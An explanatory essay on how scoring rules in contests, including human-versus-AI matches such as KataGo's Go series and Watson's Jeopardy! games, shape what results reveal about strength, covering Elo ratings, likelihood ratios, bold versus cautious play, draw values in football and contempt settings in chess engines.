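# How contest scoring rules decide what human-versus-AI results can reveal

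## What a contest result can say about strength

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a series against the Go program KataGo, and headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported a human victory over AI. Shin had started with two extra stones on the board and a time advantage. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says these were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. The result therefore supports a claim about how large a head start KataGo can give the best human, which is different from the claim in the headlines.

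Contests between people and AI systems produce a winner and evidence about how capable each side is. Scoring rules affect both. They determine how many points a draw is worth, how many games count, whether a loser may try again, what head start one side gets, whether the margin of victory matters, and how prizes or medals depend on final rank. A contestant trying to win the prize will adapt its play to those rules, so two similar scores can differ greatly in how strongly they support a conclusion about strength.

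### Strength, pass criterion and result

A contest is meant to measure strength, which is how well a contestant performs across opponents and conditions when it is trying to perform well. The pass criterion is the result that counts as success for a contestant under the rules, such as winning the match, not losing it, or finishing high enough for a prize. A contest result is a single event that depends on both sides' strength, what each was playing for, the rules, and luck.

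A chess player who leads a match by one point before the last game needs only a draw to win the match. She reaches a slightly better position, her opponent offers a draw, and she accepts. In the first game, she would have played on from that position and quite possibly won. An observer who sees only the draw will conclude that the two players were about equal that day, although her strength was the same in both games and only the result she needed had changed.

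The International Chess Federation (FIDE) keeps one version of this problem out of its ratings. Under its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023), games played after one player has won a fixed-length match are not rated, unless someone requests an exception beforehand. FIDE gives no reason, though an obvious one is that neither player has much left to play for. Games in which one player needs only a draw still count in full.

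Rating methods generally assume that everyone is trying. Max Euwe, then president of FIDE, wrote of chess players in the introductory note to Arpad Elo's *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978): "They do their best and wish their performances to be measured." This is a fair working assumption for people who play for years and care about their ratings, but a much less reliable one for a contestant, human or machine, that gains nothing from any result better than a pass.

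### The Elo scale and the performance rating

Elo was a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation. On the scale that carries his name, the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players, meaning the average points per game with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If D is a contestant's rating minus its opponent's rating, the usual formula for the expected score E is

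E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For D = 100, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or about 0.64. The opponent's expected score is the remaining 0.36. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

Elo used a slightly different curve. He assumed that a player's performances are normally distributed around an average, with a standard deviation of 200 points, and he derived the expected score from the chance that one player would outperform the other in a given game. FIDE still uses a table of this kind, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula above as a close approximation. For a difference of 100 points, the table and the formula both give an expected score of 0.64.

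An expected score is easy to misread as a chance of winning. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo therefore use the term "points expectation" instead, and define it as the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. A contestant with an expected score of 0.64 might win 64 games in 100 and lose 36, or win 28 and draw 72. These records are equivalent under the Elo formula but produce different pass rates. If only a win passes, the first contestant passes 64% of the time and the second 28%. If a draw also passes, the first still passes 64% of the time and the second always does.

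Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating that a program has earned only against other programs is a poor guide to how it would score against people until enough games link the two groups.

A performance rating is the rating that would predict the score a contestant made against its opponents. Elo computes it by adding the rating difference that corresponds to the percentage score to the opponents' average rating. Suppose a program scores 5½ points out of 10 against opponents rated 2700. In FIDE's tables, a score of 55% corresponds to a difference of 36 points, so the performance rating is 2736. Another half point would raise it to 2772.

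A performance rating describes a set of games, and it can differ considerably from the contestant's strength. Elo warned that even a long series may not reflect a player's strength accurately, and he asked for at least thirty games before anyone trusts a rating calculated this way. Even if two equal players play thirty games without a draw, luck alone will typically shift the performance rating by about 63 points up or down (one standard deviation, by the formula above). For a single game the figure is nearly 350 points, which makes the rating too imprecise to be of much use. Most famous contests between humans and machines are much shorter than thirty games.

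### The likelihood ratio

Short contests still provide some evidence of strength, and the likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of the result if the contestant is strong, divided by the probability of the same result if the contestant is weak. A ratio of 1 means the result does not help distinguish the two. A ratio of 10 is substantial evidence that the contestant is strong, and a ratio below 1 favours the conclusion that it is weak.

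Suppose a contestant is either strong, winning 55% of its games against a certain opponent, or weak, winning 45%, and there are no draws. If the contestant plays one game and wins, the likelihood ratio in favor of its being strong is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. An observer who considered the two possibilities equally likely before the game should now be only 55% confident that the contestant is strong.

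Ratios from independent games multiply, and each loss cancels a win. A 6–4 result leaves two net wins and a ratio of about 1.5, while a 10–0 sweep gives about 7.4. A ratio of 20 requires a lead of fifteen wins, which a contestant of the strong kind would take 150 games on average to build.

One game is stronger evidence when the possible strengths being compared are further apart. The 55% and 45% contestants differ by only about 70 Elo points, so a single win is weak evidence of which one is playing. A contestant equal to its opponent wins half the time, while one that is 400 points weaker wins about 9% of the time. A win is therefore 5.5 times as likely from the equal contestant, which makes it respectable evidence for distinguishing those two.

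The probabilities in the ratio also have to describe what the contestant was actually trying to do. Imagine a game in which a draw is enough to pass. The strong contestant steers for the draw and gets it 90% of the time, and the weak one gets it 80% of the time. A draw then has a ratio of about 1.13, which is close to nothing. Now let an observer assume, wrongly, that both kinds would have been playing to win, in which case the strong one would have drawn 25% of its games and the weak one 50%. That observer will count the same draw as evidence of weakness, at two to one. (All of these figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same with real ones.)

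### Equal strength, different spread

Two contestants can be equally strong and still produce very different records. Suppose each is exactly as strong as its opponent, with an expected score of 0.5 per game. The first draws 80% of its games and wins and loses 10% each, while the second never draws and wins half its games. Over ten games, the first will score 7 points or more in about one match in 140. The second will do so in about one in six, more than twenty times as often. Where the rules reward an outstanding score, a contestant may therefore have reason to choose bold play, which widens the spread of results, over cautious play.

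Elo's scale can't represent this difference because it gives every player the same spread of 200 points. *Ratings Variability Measure* (Glickman, 2024) proposes that the US Chess federation publish a separate figure for it. The method calculates a performance rating for each tournament a player has entered in the past three years, then takes the standard deviation of those ratings, giving more weight to recent and longer events. In an invented example of a player with eight tournaments and 35 games, the average performance rating is 1815, the ratings for single tournaments range from 1520 to 1946, and the standard deviation is 133.5 points.

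These results don't show that the player is erratic, because the tournaments in the example are only three to six games long. By the Elo formula, a perfectly steady player with the same share of draws (14 of 35 games) would show a spread of roughly 130 points over events of that length from luck alone. The measure includes both real variation and chance, and it can't separate them with so few games per event. The same problem arises when an AI system does brilliantly in one short match and badly in the next.

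### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A contest result can be evidence for a lower bound or an upper bound on a contestant's strength. Winning every game is the clearest evidence for a lower bound. The table gives the chance of winning all three games, with no draws, for contestants stronger than their opponent by different amounts.

| Rating lead over the opponent | Expected score per game | Chance of winning all three |
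|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 75% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 97% |

A 3–0 result is six times as probable for a contestant 400 points ahead as for an equal one, so it is fairly strong evidence against equality. It is only 1.3 times as probable with an 800-point lead as with a 400-point lead, so the sweep raises the minimum plausible lead but sets no maximum. For the same reason, the usual performance rating calculation has no answer for a perfect score. FIDE describes the rating difference as indeterminate and enters a notional 800 points, while Glickman deducts a quarter of a point from the score to make the calculation possible. Three wins against an opponent rated 2700 give a performance rating of 3500 under FIDE's convention and about 3117 under Glickman's.

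A 3–0 result sets a floor on a contestant's strength more firmly than a 0–3 result sets a ceiling, because a contestant that loses may not have been trying to win. If everyone always tried to win, the two limits would be equally firm. Ability limits how often a contestant can win, whatever its goal, but even the strongest player can lose every game on purpose, or lose some by saving effort, experimenting, or taking a risk that the pass criterion made worthwhile.

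Doubt about whether a contestant is trying can make a loss much weaker evidence about its strength while leaving the evidence from a win unchanged. Suppose a strong contestant wins 90% of its games when it tries and a weak one wins 30%. If the contestant is certainly trying, a win favours its being strong by 3 to 1 and a loss favours its being weak by 7 to 1, so a loss is more informative. Now suppose either kind of contestant has a 50% chance of not trying, and always loses when it doesn't try. The chance of a win halves to 45% for the strong contestant and 15% for the weak one, so a win still favours strength by 3 to 1. The chance of a loss rises to 55% for the strong contestant and 85% for the weak one, so a loss now favours weakness by only about 1.5 to 1.

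The example assumes that strong and weak contestants hold back equally often. If strong contestants hold back more often, the ratios change again, and a loss can even become slightly more likely from a strong contestant than from a weak one. But however often each kind holds back, a contestant that could win only 1% of its games at full effort cannot win more than that by pursuing a different goal, so a win by it would still be surprising.

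A win is also imperfect evidence of strength. A single win may be luck, and a rare one is much less surprising if the contestant made many attempts and the public heard only about the last. The larger problem is that every win is also an opponent's loss, which may not show how strong the opponent is. The win shows only that the winner was good enough to beat the opponent as the opponent chose to play that day, with whatever head start the rules allowed.

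## How playing for a target changes the risks worth taking

A player who is weaker in every game can still be the favourite to win a match. The match goes to whoever finishes ahead, so the margin of victory or defeat doesn't matter. A player who knows the score can therefore take risks when behind and avoid them when ahead. Over a short match, this can outweigh a modest difference in strength.

### A two-game match

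*Introduction to Probability* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 2008) includes an exercise about Boris, a chess player who meets a stronger opponent in a two-game match. A win earns one point and a draw half a point, and a sudden-death game settles a 1–1 tie. Before each game, Boris chooses a style. If he plays boldly, he wins with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses. If he plays cautiously, he draws with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses.

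Half a point nine times in ten averages 0.45, so both styles have the same expected score. By the Elo formula, Boris is about 35 points weaker than his opponent whichever style he picks.

If he plays boldly throughout, he wins the match about 43% of the time. If he plays cautiously in both regular games, he must draw both and then win the sudden-death game with bold play, which happens about 36% of the time. He does much better by playing boldly except when he is ahead. Write p_w for the probability that bold play wins and p_d for the probability that cautious play draws. Boris can then win the match in three ways:

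- He wins the first game and draws the second: p_w·p_d = 0.405.
- He wins, loses, and wins in sudden death: p_w²(1 − p_d) = 0.020.
- He loses, wins, and wins in sudden death: (1 − p_w)p_w² = 0.111.

The total is 0.537 (before rounding the parts), so the weaker player is the favourite.

Boris can find this plan by working backwards from the end of the match. His chance of winning in sudden death is 0.45, so a tie after two games counts as a 0.45 chance of winning the match. He can then use that value to compare the two styles for the second game at each possible score after the first.

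| Score before game two | Chance of winning the match if bold | Chance if cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead 1–0 | 0.698 | 0.945 |
| Level ½–½ | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Behind 0–1 | 0.203 | 0 |

When Boris is ahead after the first game, cautious play wins the match immediately nine times in ten and otherwise leads to sudden death, so his chance of winning the match is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945. When he is behind, even a draw loses the match, so he must play boldly, and his chance is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. If he chooses the better style for each score, his chance of winning the match is 0.45 × 0.945 + 0.55 × 0.2025 = 0.537 with a bold start and only 0.425 with a cautious one.

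The advantage comes from seeing the score. If Boris had to commit to his styles for both games in advance, two cautious games would give him a 36% chance of winning the match, and any other combination would give him 42.5%. Choosing the second style after the first result adds 11 percentage points to the higher figure. As Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out, his opponent has no such choice.

Boris averages 0.9 points out of 2 in the regular games however he plays, but switching changes how those points are spread across matches. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* gives the possible results of the same match. Boris wins 1½–½ in 40.5% of matches, ties in 29%, and loses 0–2 in 30%. Because he wins by one point and loses by two, he can win more matches than he loses while averaging less than half the points.

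Switching styles also makes the match result poor evidence of strength. A player equal to the opponent who always played boldly would win the match 50% of the time, against 54% for Boris. A match win therefore very slightly favours the weaker player, with a likelihood ratio of 0.93. If the equal player also switched styles and could always hold a draw, he would win 62.5% of matches, but the ratio would still be only 1.16. Points are a better guide to strength. Over 100 such matches, Boris would win about 54 but score only about 90 of the 200 points in the regular games. That score correctly places him 35 Elo points below his opponent.

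### Two losing styles

*Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) studies the general problem. In its model, a match has a fixed number of games and no sudden death. One player chooses a bold or a cautious style before each game, and the other plays the same way throughout. Each style gives the player who chooses it fixed probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. That player's gain is the probability of winning the match minus the probability of losing it, so a tied match counts as zero. The paper calls the player weak if neither style wins more often than it loses.

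In one example, bold play wins 43% of games and loses 57%, while cautious play wins 6%, draws 84% and loses 10%. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the average gain per game is −0.14 with bold play and −0.04 with cautious play.

In a two-game match the player should start boldly. She wins the first game 43% of the time and then plays cautiously, because a win or a draw in the second game wins her the match. She wins the match this way with probability 0.43 × 0.90, or 38.7%. If she loses the first game, she plays boldly again, because she now needs a win to tie. She loses both games with probability 0.57 × 0.57, or 32.5%. The remaining 28.8% of matches are ties. She is therefore 6.2 percentage points more likely to win the match than to lose it, even though she scores only 44% of the available points.

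Without draws, a player whose styles both lose more often than they win has a negative gain at every match length, since she has no way to hold on to a lead. Anselmi and Gaujal prove a more general condition, that a weak player can have a positive gain only if cautious play loses less often than bold play wins. Their proof compares her with an imaginary player whose single style wins as often as her bold play and loses as rarely as her cautious play. If even that style doesn't win more often than it loses, switching between the real ones can't produce a positive gain. The example meets the condition, since cautious play loses 10% of the time and bold play wins 43%, but meeting it doesn't guarantee a positive gain.

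### Adding more games

Anselmi and Gaujal prove that if neither style can produce a draw, adding one game to a match of even length never helps a weak player. After an even number of decisive games, the difference between wins and losses is also even. If the difference is two or more, one extra game can't change who wins the match. If the score is level, she is at least as likely to lose the extra game as to win it.

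The rule can fail when draws are possible. In one counterexample, bold play wins 40% of games and loses 60%, while cautious play wins 15%, draws 70% and loses 15%. The best possible gain, measured as the probability of winning the match minus the probability of losing it, is 0.0375 over two games and 0.0525 over three.

Draws are also possible in the 43% example, but there the odd lengths are still worse than the even lengths next to them. Working backwards from the end of each match gives these figures:

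| Games in the match | Best possible gain | Best style in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.040 | Cautious |
| 2 | 0.062 | Bold |
| 3 | 0.043 | Cautious |
| 4 | 0.072 | Bold |
| 5 | 0.057 | Cautious |
| 6 | 0.063 | Bold |

In a match of three or five games, the player does best to begin cautiously. She will usually draw, which leaves an even number of games to play.

If both styles lose on average, the stronger side will almost certainly win a long enough match, so the player's gain approaches −1 as the match gets longer. In this example, her wins minus losses fall by at least 0.04 per game on average. After 10,000 games she is at least 400 behind on average, while luck typically shifts the difference by no more than about 100.

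This can take a long time if the player is only slightly weaker. Anselmi and Gaujal give another example in which bold play wins 49% and loses 51%, and cautious play wins 2%, draws 95% and loses 3%. The best match length for her is 32 games, with a gain of about 0.45, even though she is weaker than her opponent in every game, by at most 7 Elo points. A player who never drew and never changed style would need to be nearly 40 points stronger than the opponent to have the same gain over 32 games.

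The long-run result is different if cautious play always draws, because the player can then keep any lead. She can play boldly until she is one game ahead and draw the rest, a plan that Anselmi and Gaujal call catenaccio, after a defensive system in Italian football. Let r be the chance that she ever gets one game ahead if the match has no end and bold play never draws. She either wins the first game, or loses it and must then gain two games, which has probability r². If p_l is the probability that bold play loses, then r = p_w + p_l·r², and the solution for a weaker player is r = p_w/p_l. If bold play wins 43% of games and loses 57%, r is about 0.75, so she would win about three-quarters of very long matches.

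No real contestant can always draw at will, and even small departures from that certainty matter. If cautious play wins and loses equally often instead of always drawing, the player's lead drifts up and down and eventually stops mattering. Her best possible gain is still never negative, but it falls to zero as the match gets longer.

### Bold play in unfavourable games

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied the same problem for gamblers in a 1965 book. In the game of red-and-black, a gambler makes a series of even-money bets, each with the same chance of winning, until she reaches a target sum or goes broke. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares two ways to bet. A timid gambler always makes the minimum bet. A bold gambler stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. For example, a bold gambler with 12 units and a target of 16 bets 4.

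Dubins and Savage showed that bold play is an optimal strategy whenever the chance of winning each bet is one half or less. *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Pontiggia, 2005) cites both this result and a later one by Sheldon Ross, that betting one unit at a time is optimal in favourable games.

Bet size can greatly change the chance of reaching a target. Suppose a gambler has 8 units, needs 16, and wins each bet with probability 0.45. She reaches 16 units 45% of the time if she stakes all 8 at once, but only 16.7% of the time if she bets one unit at a time. If she instead wins each bet with probability 0.55, she succeeds 55% of the time with the single large bet and 83.3% of the time betting one unit at a time.

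Bold betting works better here because the gambler loses an average of a tenth of a unit for every unit she stakes on an even-money bet with a 45% chance of winning. If she stakes all 8 of her units at once, she loses 0.8 on average. If she bets one unit at a time, she makes about 53 bets on average and loses about 5.3 units. Since she finishes with either 16 units or nothing, her chance of success is her average final sum divided by 16, which is 7.2/16 for bold betting and about 2.7/16 for cautious betting. A weaker side therefore does best to stake as little in total as it can, while a stronger side benefits from a longer game.

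Bold play isn't always the best choice if the casino limits the size of each bet. Earlier work had shown that it remains optimal when the limit equals the target divided by a whole number, such as a half or a third of the target. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) proved in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that it may not be optimal for some limits in between, including those between a quarter and a third. Whether a contestant should play as boldly as possible therefore depends on how much the rules let them risk at once.

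### Opponents who respond

The least realistic part of the example is that Boris's opponent plays the same way whatever the score. A chess player who is a point behind will avoid quiet positions and make a draw harder to get. A reader on Cut the Knot's page similarly objects that the plan depends on the opponent's style and on an ability to draw "under all circumstances". If Boris's cautious play held the draw only 60% of the time when he was ahead, his chance of winning the match would fall from 54% to 46%. He is the favourite only if he can hold the draw at least 75% of the time.

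A player also cannot pick a style with known odds. Both players shape a chess position, and a player who is comfortable in sharp attacks may defend badly. The probabilities in these models describe a style played against a particular opponent, and they can change when that opponent notices what the player is doing.

Pontiggia analyses a version of red-and-black in which two players both choose how much to bet. They share a fixed number of units, and each tries to win them all. In each round they simultaneously bet at least one unit each, and the winner takes the loser's stake. A larger bet improves a player's chance of winning the round. If the underdog bets a and the opponent bets b, the underdog wins with probability w·a/(a + b), where w is a handicap below 1.

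In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing only their own strategy, the underdog bets everything and the favourite bets one unit. The underdog can then win only one unit per round, and a single loss ruins them.

Suppose that each player has 5 units, w is 0.9, and the underdog bets everything each round. If the favourite also bet everything, the match would end in one round and the underdog would win 45% of the time. If the favourite bets one unit at a time instead, the underdog has to win five rounds in a row, and the chance falls to 29.5%. If the underdog bet one unit at a time too, it would be 26.8%. Bold play is still right for the underdog, but the favourite's caution removes most of its benefit.

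A bold bet is also worth the risk only if it brings some advantage. Pontiggia notes that if the chance of winning a round doesn't depend on the bets, it is an equilibrium for both players to bet one unit every time. A larger stake then risks more of a player's own money without improving the odds or increasing the prize, which is the opponent's stake.

### Watson's wagers on Jeopardy!

IBM's Watson system made this kind of calculation while competing on *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which three contestants buzz in to answer clues worth different amounts of money. A few clues are Daily Doubles, which one contestant answers alone after choosing how much to bet. In Final Jeopardy, the last round, all three write down secret bets before they see the clue.

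Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, describe how the system chose its bets. They trained a neural network on millions of simulated games to estimate V, the probability that Watson would go on to win from a given position. If Watson had a score of S and a probability p of answering correctly, the value of a Daily Double bet was

E(bet) = p·V(S + bet) + (1 − p)·V(S − bet)

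A player who wanted the highest average score would bet the maximum whenever its answer was more likely to be right than wrong. Watson chose its bets according to how they would affect its chance of winning the game. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000, each opponent had $4,200, and Watson was 75% confident of its answer. The best bet under its formula was about $9,300. At 45% confidence it would have been $5, the minimum, and at 85% the full $11,000.

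Watson bet $6,700, less than the formula recommended, because the team had added limits on risk. They distrusted some of the estimates behind the formula and found its recommended bets frightening. In this case, the smaller bet lowered Watson's estimated chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4%, but if Watson answered wrong, its chance would be more than 10 percentage points higher than with the larger bet.

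Human contestants bet far less. Tesauro and colleagues found that the average bet on the last Daily Double in more than 2,200 past episodes was $2,870, compared with the $6,220 recommended by their simulations. They could not see how confident each contestant had been, so they estimated the resulting loss as a range. Players in the lead lost between 0.9 and 2.2 percentage points of winning probability per bet. Players who were behind lost between 4.8 and 5.5 points, which is consistent with caution hurting players most when they need to catch up.

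One contestant in second place had $10,400, against opponents with $11,400 and $9,400, with eight clues left before the final round. The contestant bet $1,000, answered correctly, and went on to win. Assuming a 70% chance of a correct answer, that bet gave a 36.6% chance of winning the game, while betting everything would have given 49.9%. A wrong answer after the larger bet would have left almost no chance of winning, which may be why people avoid it. These figures treat winning as the only goal, and a contestant who also dreads finishing with nothing might reasonably prefer the smaller bet.

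IBM had to choose a goal for Watson too. In practice games, Watson maximised its chance of finishing first. For the televised match in 2011 against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions, the team debated how much second place was worth and settled on half a win. This was equivalent to maximising the chance of finishing first minus the chance of finishing last, so Watson would take a risk only if it raised the chance of finishing first by more than the chance of finishing last. Based on the prizes of $1,000,000, $300,000 and $200,000, second place would have been worth only an eighth of a win. Watson therefore played more cautiously than the prize money justified. It won easily, with $77,147 against $24,000 and $21,600.

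Better decisions about risk won Watson many more games. In simulations, it won 50% of games with simple rules for betting, choosing clues and buzzing, and 70% with its full set of strategies. Its ability to answer questions was the same in both cases, so someone judging that ability from a win could easily credit it with the effect of better strategy.

A deliberate wrong answer can be a good move. Suppose Watson is on the last clue before Final Jeopardy with $6,000, and its opponents have $10,000 and −$1,000. Peter Gordon, a puzzle editor, suggested that Watson bet $1,000 and answer incorrectly on purpose, which would leave it with exactly half the leader's score. The leader could then guarantee at least a tie for first by betting nothing. If the leader did so, Watson could tie by betting everything and answering the final clue correctly. A tie for first counts as a win in regular episodes,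 so Watson would need one correct answer instead of two. An observer might conclude that Watson did not know the answer to the earlier clue.

The team also had to predict how people would respond. They expected strong players to bet almost everything on Daily Doubles against Watson, as underdogs should, and they did. Final Jeopardy was harder to predict because each player's best bet can depend on the other's. Suppose the leader has $12,000, the second player has $8,400, and the third is out of contention. The leader usually bets $4,801, enough to stay ahead if the second player doubles up. The second player can then bet $1,200 or less and win whenever the leader is wrong. A leader who expects this can bet only $2,000 and win regardless of the answers, but that small bet loses if the second player stakes everything and is right.

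Watson's Final Jeopardy bets were designed to beat the way people had bet in the past. Tesauro and colleagues recognised that an opponent who studied Watson for long enough might learn to exploit this. In the practice games, each contestant played Watson only two or three times and watched one or two more games, so they had little chance to learn. Watson won 39 of its 55 practice games against former champions, but it might have won fewer if they had known its betting habits.

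## What a draw is worth

Every contest that allows draws must assign them a value, and a contestant that plays to pass will adjust to that value. The player in Anselmi and Gaujal's first example can play cautiously (6% wins, 84% draws, 10% losses) or boldly (43% wins, 57% losses). Suppose each game counts separately, so she has no lead to protect and wants only the best average result. The table gives that average under four common scoring rules.

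| Rule | Value of win, draw, loss | Cautious | Bold | Better style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw is half a point | 1, ½, 0 | 0.48 | 0.43 | Cautious |
| Draw is full success | 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | Cautious |
| Win-only | 1, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.43 | Bold |
| Three points for a win | 3, 1, 0 | 1.02 | 1.29 | Bold |

If she follows the rules sensibly, she wins 6% of her games in the first two contests and 43% in the last two, even though her ability is the same throughout.

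If a win is worth 1 and a draw is worth d, cautious play averages 0.06 + 0.84d. The switch comes when d is about 0.44, above which this average exceeds 0.43. A draw worth half a point is just above that threshold, while one worth a third of a win is well below it. Other players would have different thresholds, so a small change in the rules can greatly change one contestant's play without affecting another's.

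Estimates of her strength based on her results can be badly wrong. With draws counted as half a point, as usual, her cautious games put her 14 Elo points below her opponent and her bold games put her 49 below, so a win-only rule lowers her performance rating by 35 points. The errors are far larger if the observer treats her pass rate as an expected score. Her cautious games would then put her 478 points below her opponent if only wins pass, and 382 points above if draws pass too.

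When a draw counts as full success for the human, the machine usually has to win. Chess has a format like this, called Armageddon, in which Black wins the contest if the game is drawn and White usually gets more time in return. A draw in Armageddon is weak evidence about Black's ability to win, since Black had no reason to try.

Under the half-point rule, the two sides always share one point, so whatever one gains the other loses. Under 3-1-0, a decisive game is worth three points in total and a draw only two, so both sides can gain from playing more openly. Two equal teams that draw both games against each other finish with two points each, but if they win one each, they finish with three.

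### Football's third point

Football provides a very large test of changing the value of a draw. The English Football League raised the reward for a win from two points to three in 1981, after its crowds had fallen by almost half since the 1950s, and FIFA, the sport's world governing body, adopted the rule in 1995. When the score is level, a team that scores the next goal now gains two points instead of one, while its opponent still loses one. But a team leading by a goal now loses two points instead of one if it concedes an equaliser, so the same rule gives it more reason to defend.

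The broadest study, Moschini's *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (2010), covers 35 countries over 30 years. It found that the third point for a win led to a statistically significant fall in the share of drawn matches and a rise in the expected number of goals. Other work supports the fall in draws more than the rise in goals. *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer*, which analyses European championships from 1990 to 1997, found fewer draws but no more goals. The teams that had relied most on draws changed the most, mainly by attacking more in away games. Research at Stockholm University, using a model designed to detect changes in a series of results, also found fewer draws without more attacking play.

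Lee and Parinduri (2013), in *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?*, found no clear effect even on draws. They fitted a smooth trend to the results of 9,560 matches from 31 seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top division, and looked for a jump between the 1994–95 and 1995–96 seasons, when the rule changed. The share of decisive matches rose by about one percentage point and second-half goals by 0.12 per match, but neither estimate was statistically significant. The one clear change was that teams losing at half-time scored about 15% more goals in the second half.

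An earlier study by Dilger and Geyer compared the same league with German Cup matches and found that the rule reduced draws. Lee and Parinduri object that the shares of drawn matches in the two competitions were already diverging before 1995. Their own design also has a weakness, because a flexible trend across 31 seasons can absorb part of a real change. For the number of goals, the standard errors were larger than the estimates, so their study is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

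In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared teams' behaviour in their league with the same teams' behaviour in a competition where the rewards had not changed. Under the new rule, teams attacked more but also committed more fouls, and the number of goals stayed about the same. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less, and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. This fits the two opposite incentives created by the points, and it explains how draws could become rarer without more goals.

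The third point for a win may also make weaker teams more cautious. *Encouraging offensive play* (Csató and Winkelmann, 2025) reviews research on this question, including a study by Guedes and Machado in which underdogs in the Portuguese league became more defensive. The player with two styles would do the opposite, but her odds are fixed. A football team's opponent has also been offered the extra point, and if a stronger opponent attacks harder, the underdog may have little choice but to defend.

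The points table isn't the only thing that sets the value of a draw. Three points for a win applied in the Champions League, Europe's main club competition, both before and after it replaced its groups of four with a single table of 36 teams in 2024. Csató and Winkelmann report that draws fell from 23% of matches, the average over 21 seasons, to 15% in the first two seasons of the new format. To see whether incentives could explain the drop, they simulated both formats and calculated, for each type of match,

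I = (p_w − p_d) / (p_d − p_l)

where p_w, p_d and p_l are a team's chances of reaching its target position after a 1–0 win, a 0–0 draw and a 0–1 defeat. If a team is as likely to score the next goal as to concede it, attacking pays when I is above 1. For the strongest group of teams, aiming to qualify directly for the last 16, I was below 1 in almost every match of the old format. It ranges from 1.76 to 2.02 in the new one. A draw used to leave these teams comfortably on course, and now it often doesn't.

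About half of the increase came from the smaller share of places that carry each prize, and the rest came from the single table itself. The simulation shows that teams had a reason to avoid draws, but not that they acted on it. Csató and Winkelmann consider two seasons too few for a reliable statistical test.

These effects make it risky to rescore old results under a new rule. *Why winning a soccer game is worth 5 points* (2023) used match results to estimate which scoring rule would fit them best. It estimated that a draw should be worth almost nothing based on results from the two-point era, but a fifth of a win based on results from the three-point era. The paper concludes that nobody can find the right rule from games played under one rule, because the rule affects the results. It recommends changing the points slowly and checking the fit after each step.

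### Contempt in chess engines

A chess engine needs an explicit value for a draw before it can choose a move. The simplest value is zero, halfway between a win and a loss, which suits an opponent of equal strength. Against a weaker opponent, a draw is a poor result, so programmers added a setting called contempt. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* defines it as a draw score that reflects the estimated difference in strength between the program and its opponent.

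The first contempt factor in Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, was a fixed penalty for draws. In *Add experimental contempt factor*, Costalba (2012) explained that the engine returned a negative score instead of zero when a position repeated or when the 50-move rule ended the game (50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move). Engines measure advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. With a penalty of 30 centipawns, an engine that considers itself 20 centipawns behind will play on instead of repeating moves to draw.

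In the forum post *The importance of contempt*, Don, a developer of the Komodo engine, described why his team added the contempt setting. At a tournament in Leiden, Komodo was playing a significantly weaker program but evaluated its own position as slightly worse. It would have repeated moves for a draw, but the opponent avoided the repetition.

Don then tested several penalties against an opponent about 270 Elo points weaker, playing roughly 9,500 games with each. With no penalty, Komodo scored 83.7% and drew 19.9% of its games. With a penalty of 30, it scored 85.5% and drew 16.1%, a gain of about 29 Elo points. Wins replaced almost all the missing draws. A penalty of 40 did slightly worse than 30, although the margins of error overlap. Against an equal opponent, even a penalty of 10 lowered Komodo's performance by at least 5 Elo points.

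A larger test of Stockfish shows the trade more clearly. In *Contempt = 20*, lucasart (2014) reported 40,000 games with each setting against Stockfish 3, an older version more than 180 Elo points weaker.

| Setting | Wins | Draws | Losses | Expected score | Games won | Games not lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous default | 21,843 | 15,616 | 2,541 | 74.1% | 54.6% | 93.6% |
| Contempt of 20 | 22,721 | 14,420 | 2,859 | 74.8% | 56.8% | 92.9% |

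The contempt setting led to a net change of 1,196 fewer draws, 878 more wins and 318 more losses. Under the half-point rule, this is a small improvement of about 6 Elo points. The setting helps more in a win-only format. If the engine had only needed to avoid losing, the setting would have lowered its pass rate.

A fixed penalty works mainly when a draw is already in sight. By then the pieces may have been traded and the winning chances lost. Stockfish's developers later made contempt act earlier. Nicolet (2018), in *Contempt 20*, wrote that the feature was meant to stop the engine from simplifying too quickly when it was very slightly behind, and to keep the tension longer. The developers removed the setting three years later. Stockfish had by then adopted a neural network to judge positions, and Nicolet (2021), in *Remove the Contempt UCI option*, wrote that the team had tried hard but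 failed to make contempt work with it.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, was better suited to the idea. Since 2019 its network has predicted separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Earlier versions predicted only the expected score, which can be the same for two positions with very different prospects. A position with a 90% chance of a draw and one with a 20% chance of a draw may both be worth half a point between equals, but the second gives a stronger player far more opportunity to outplay the opponent.

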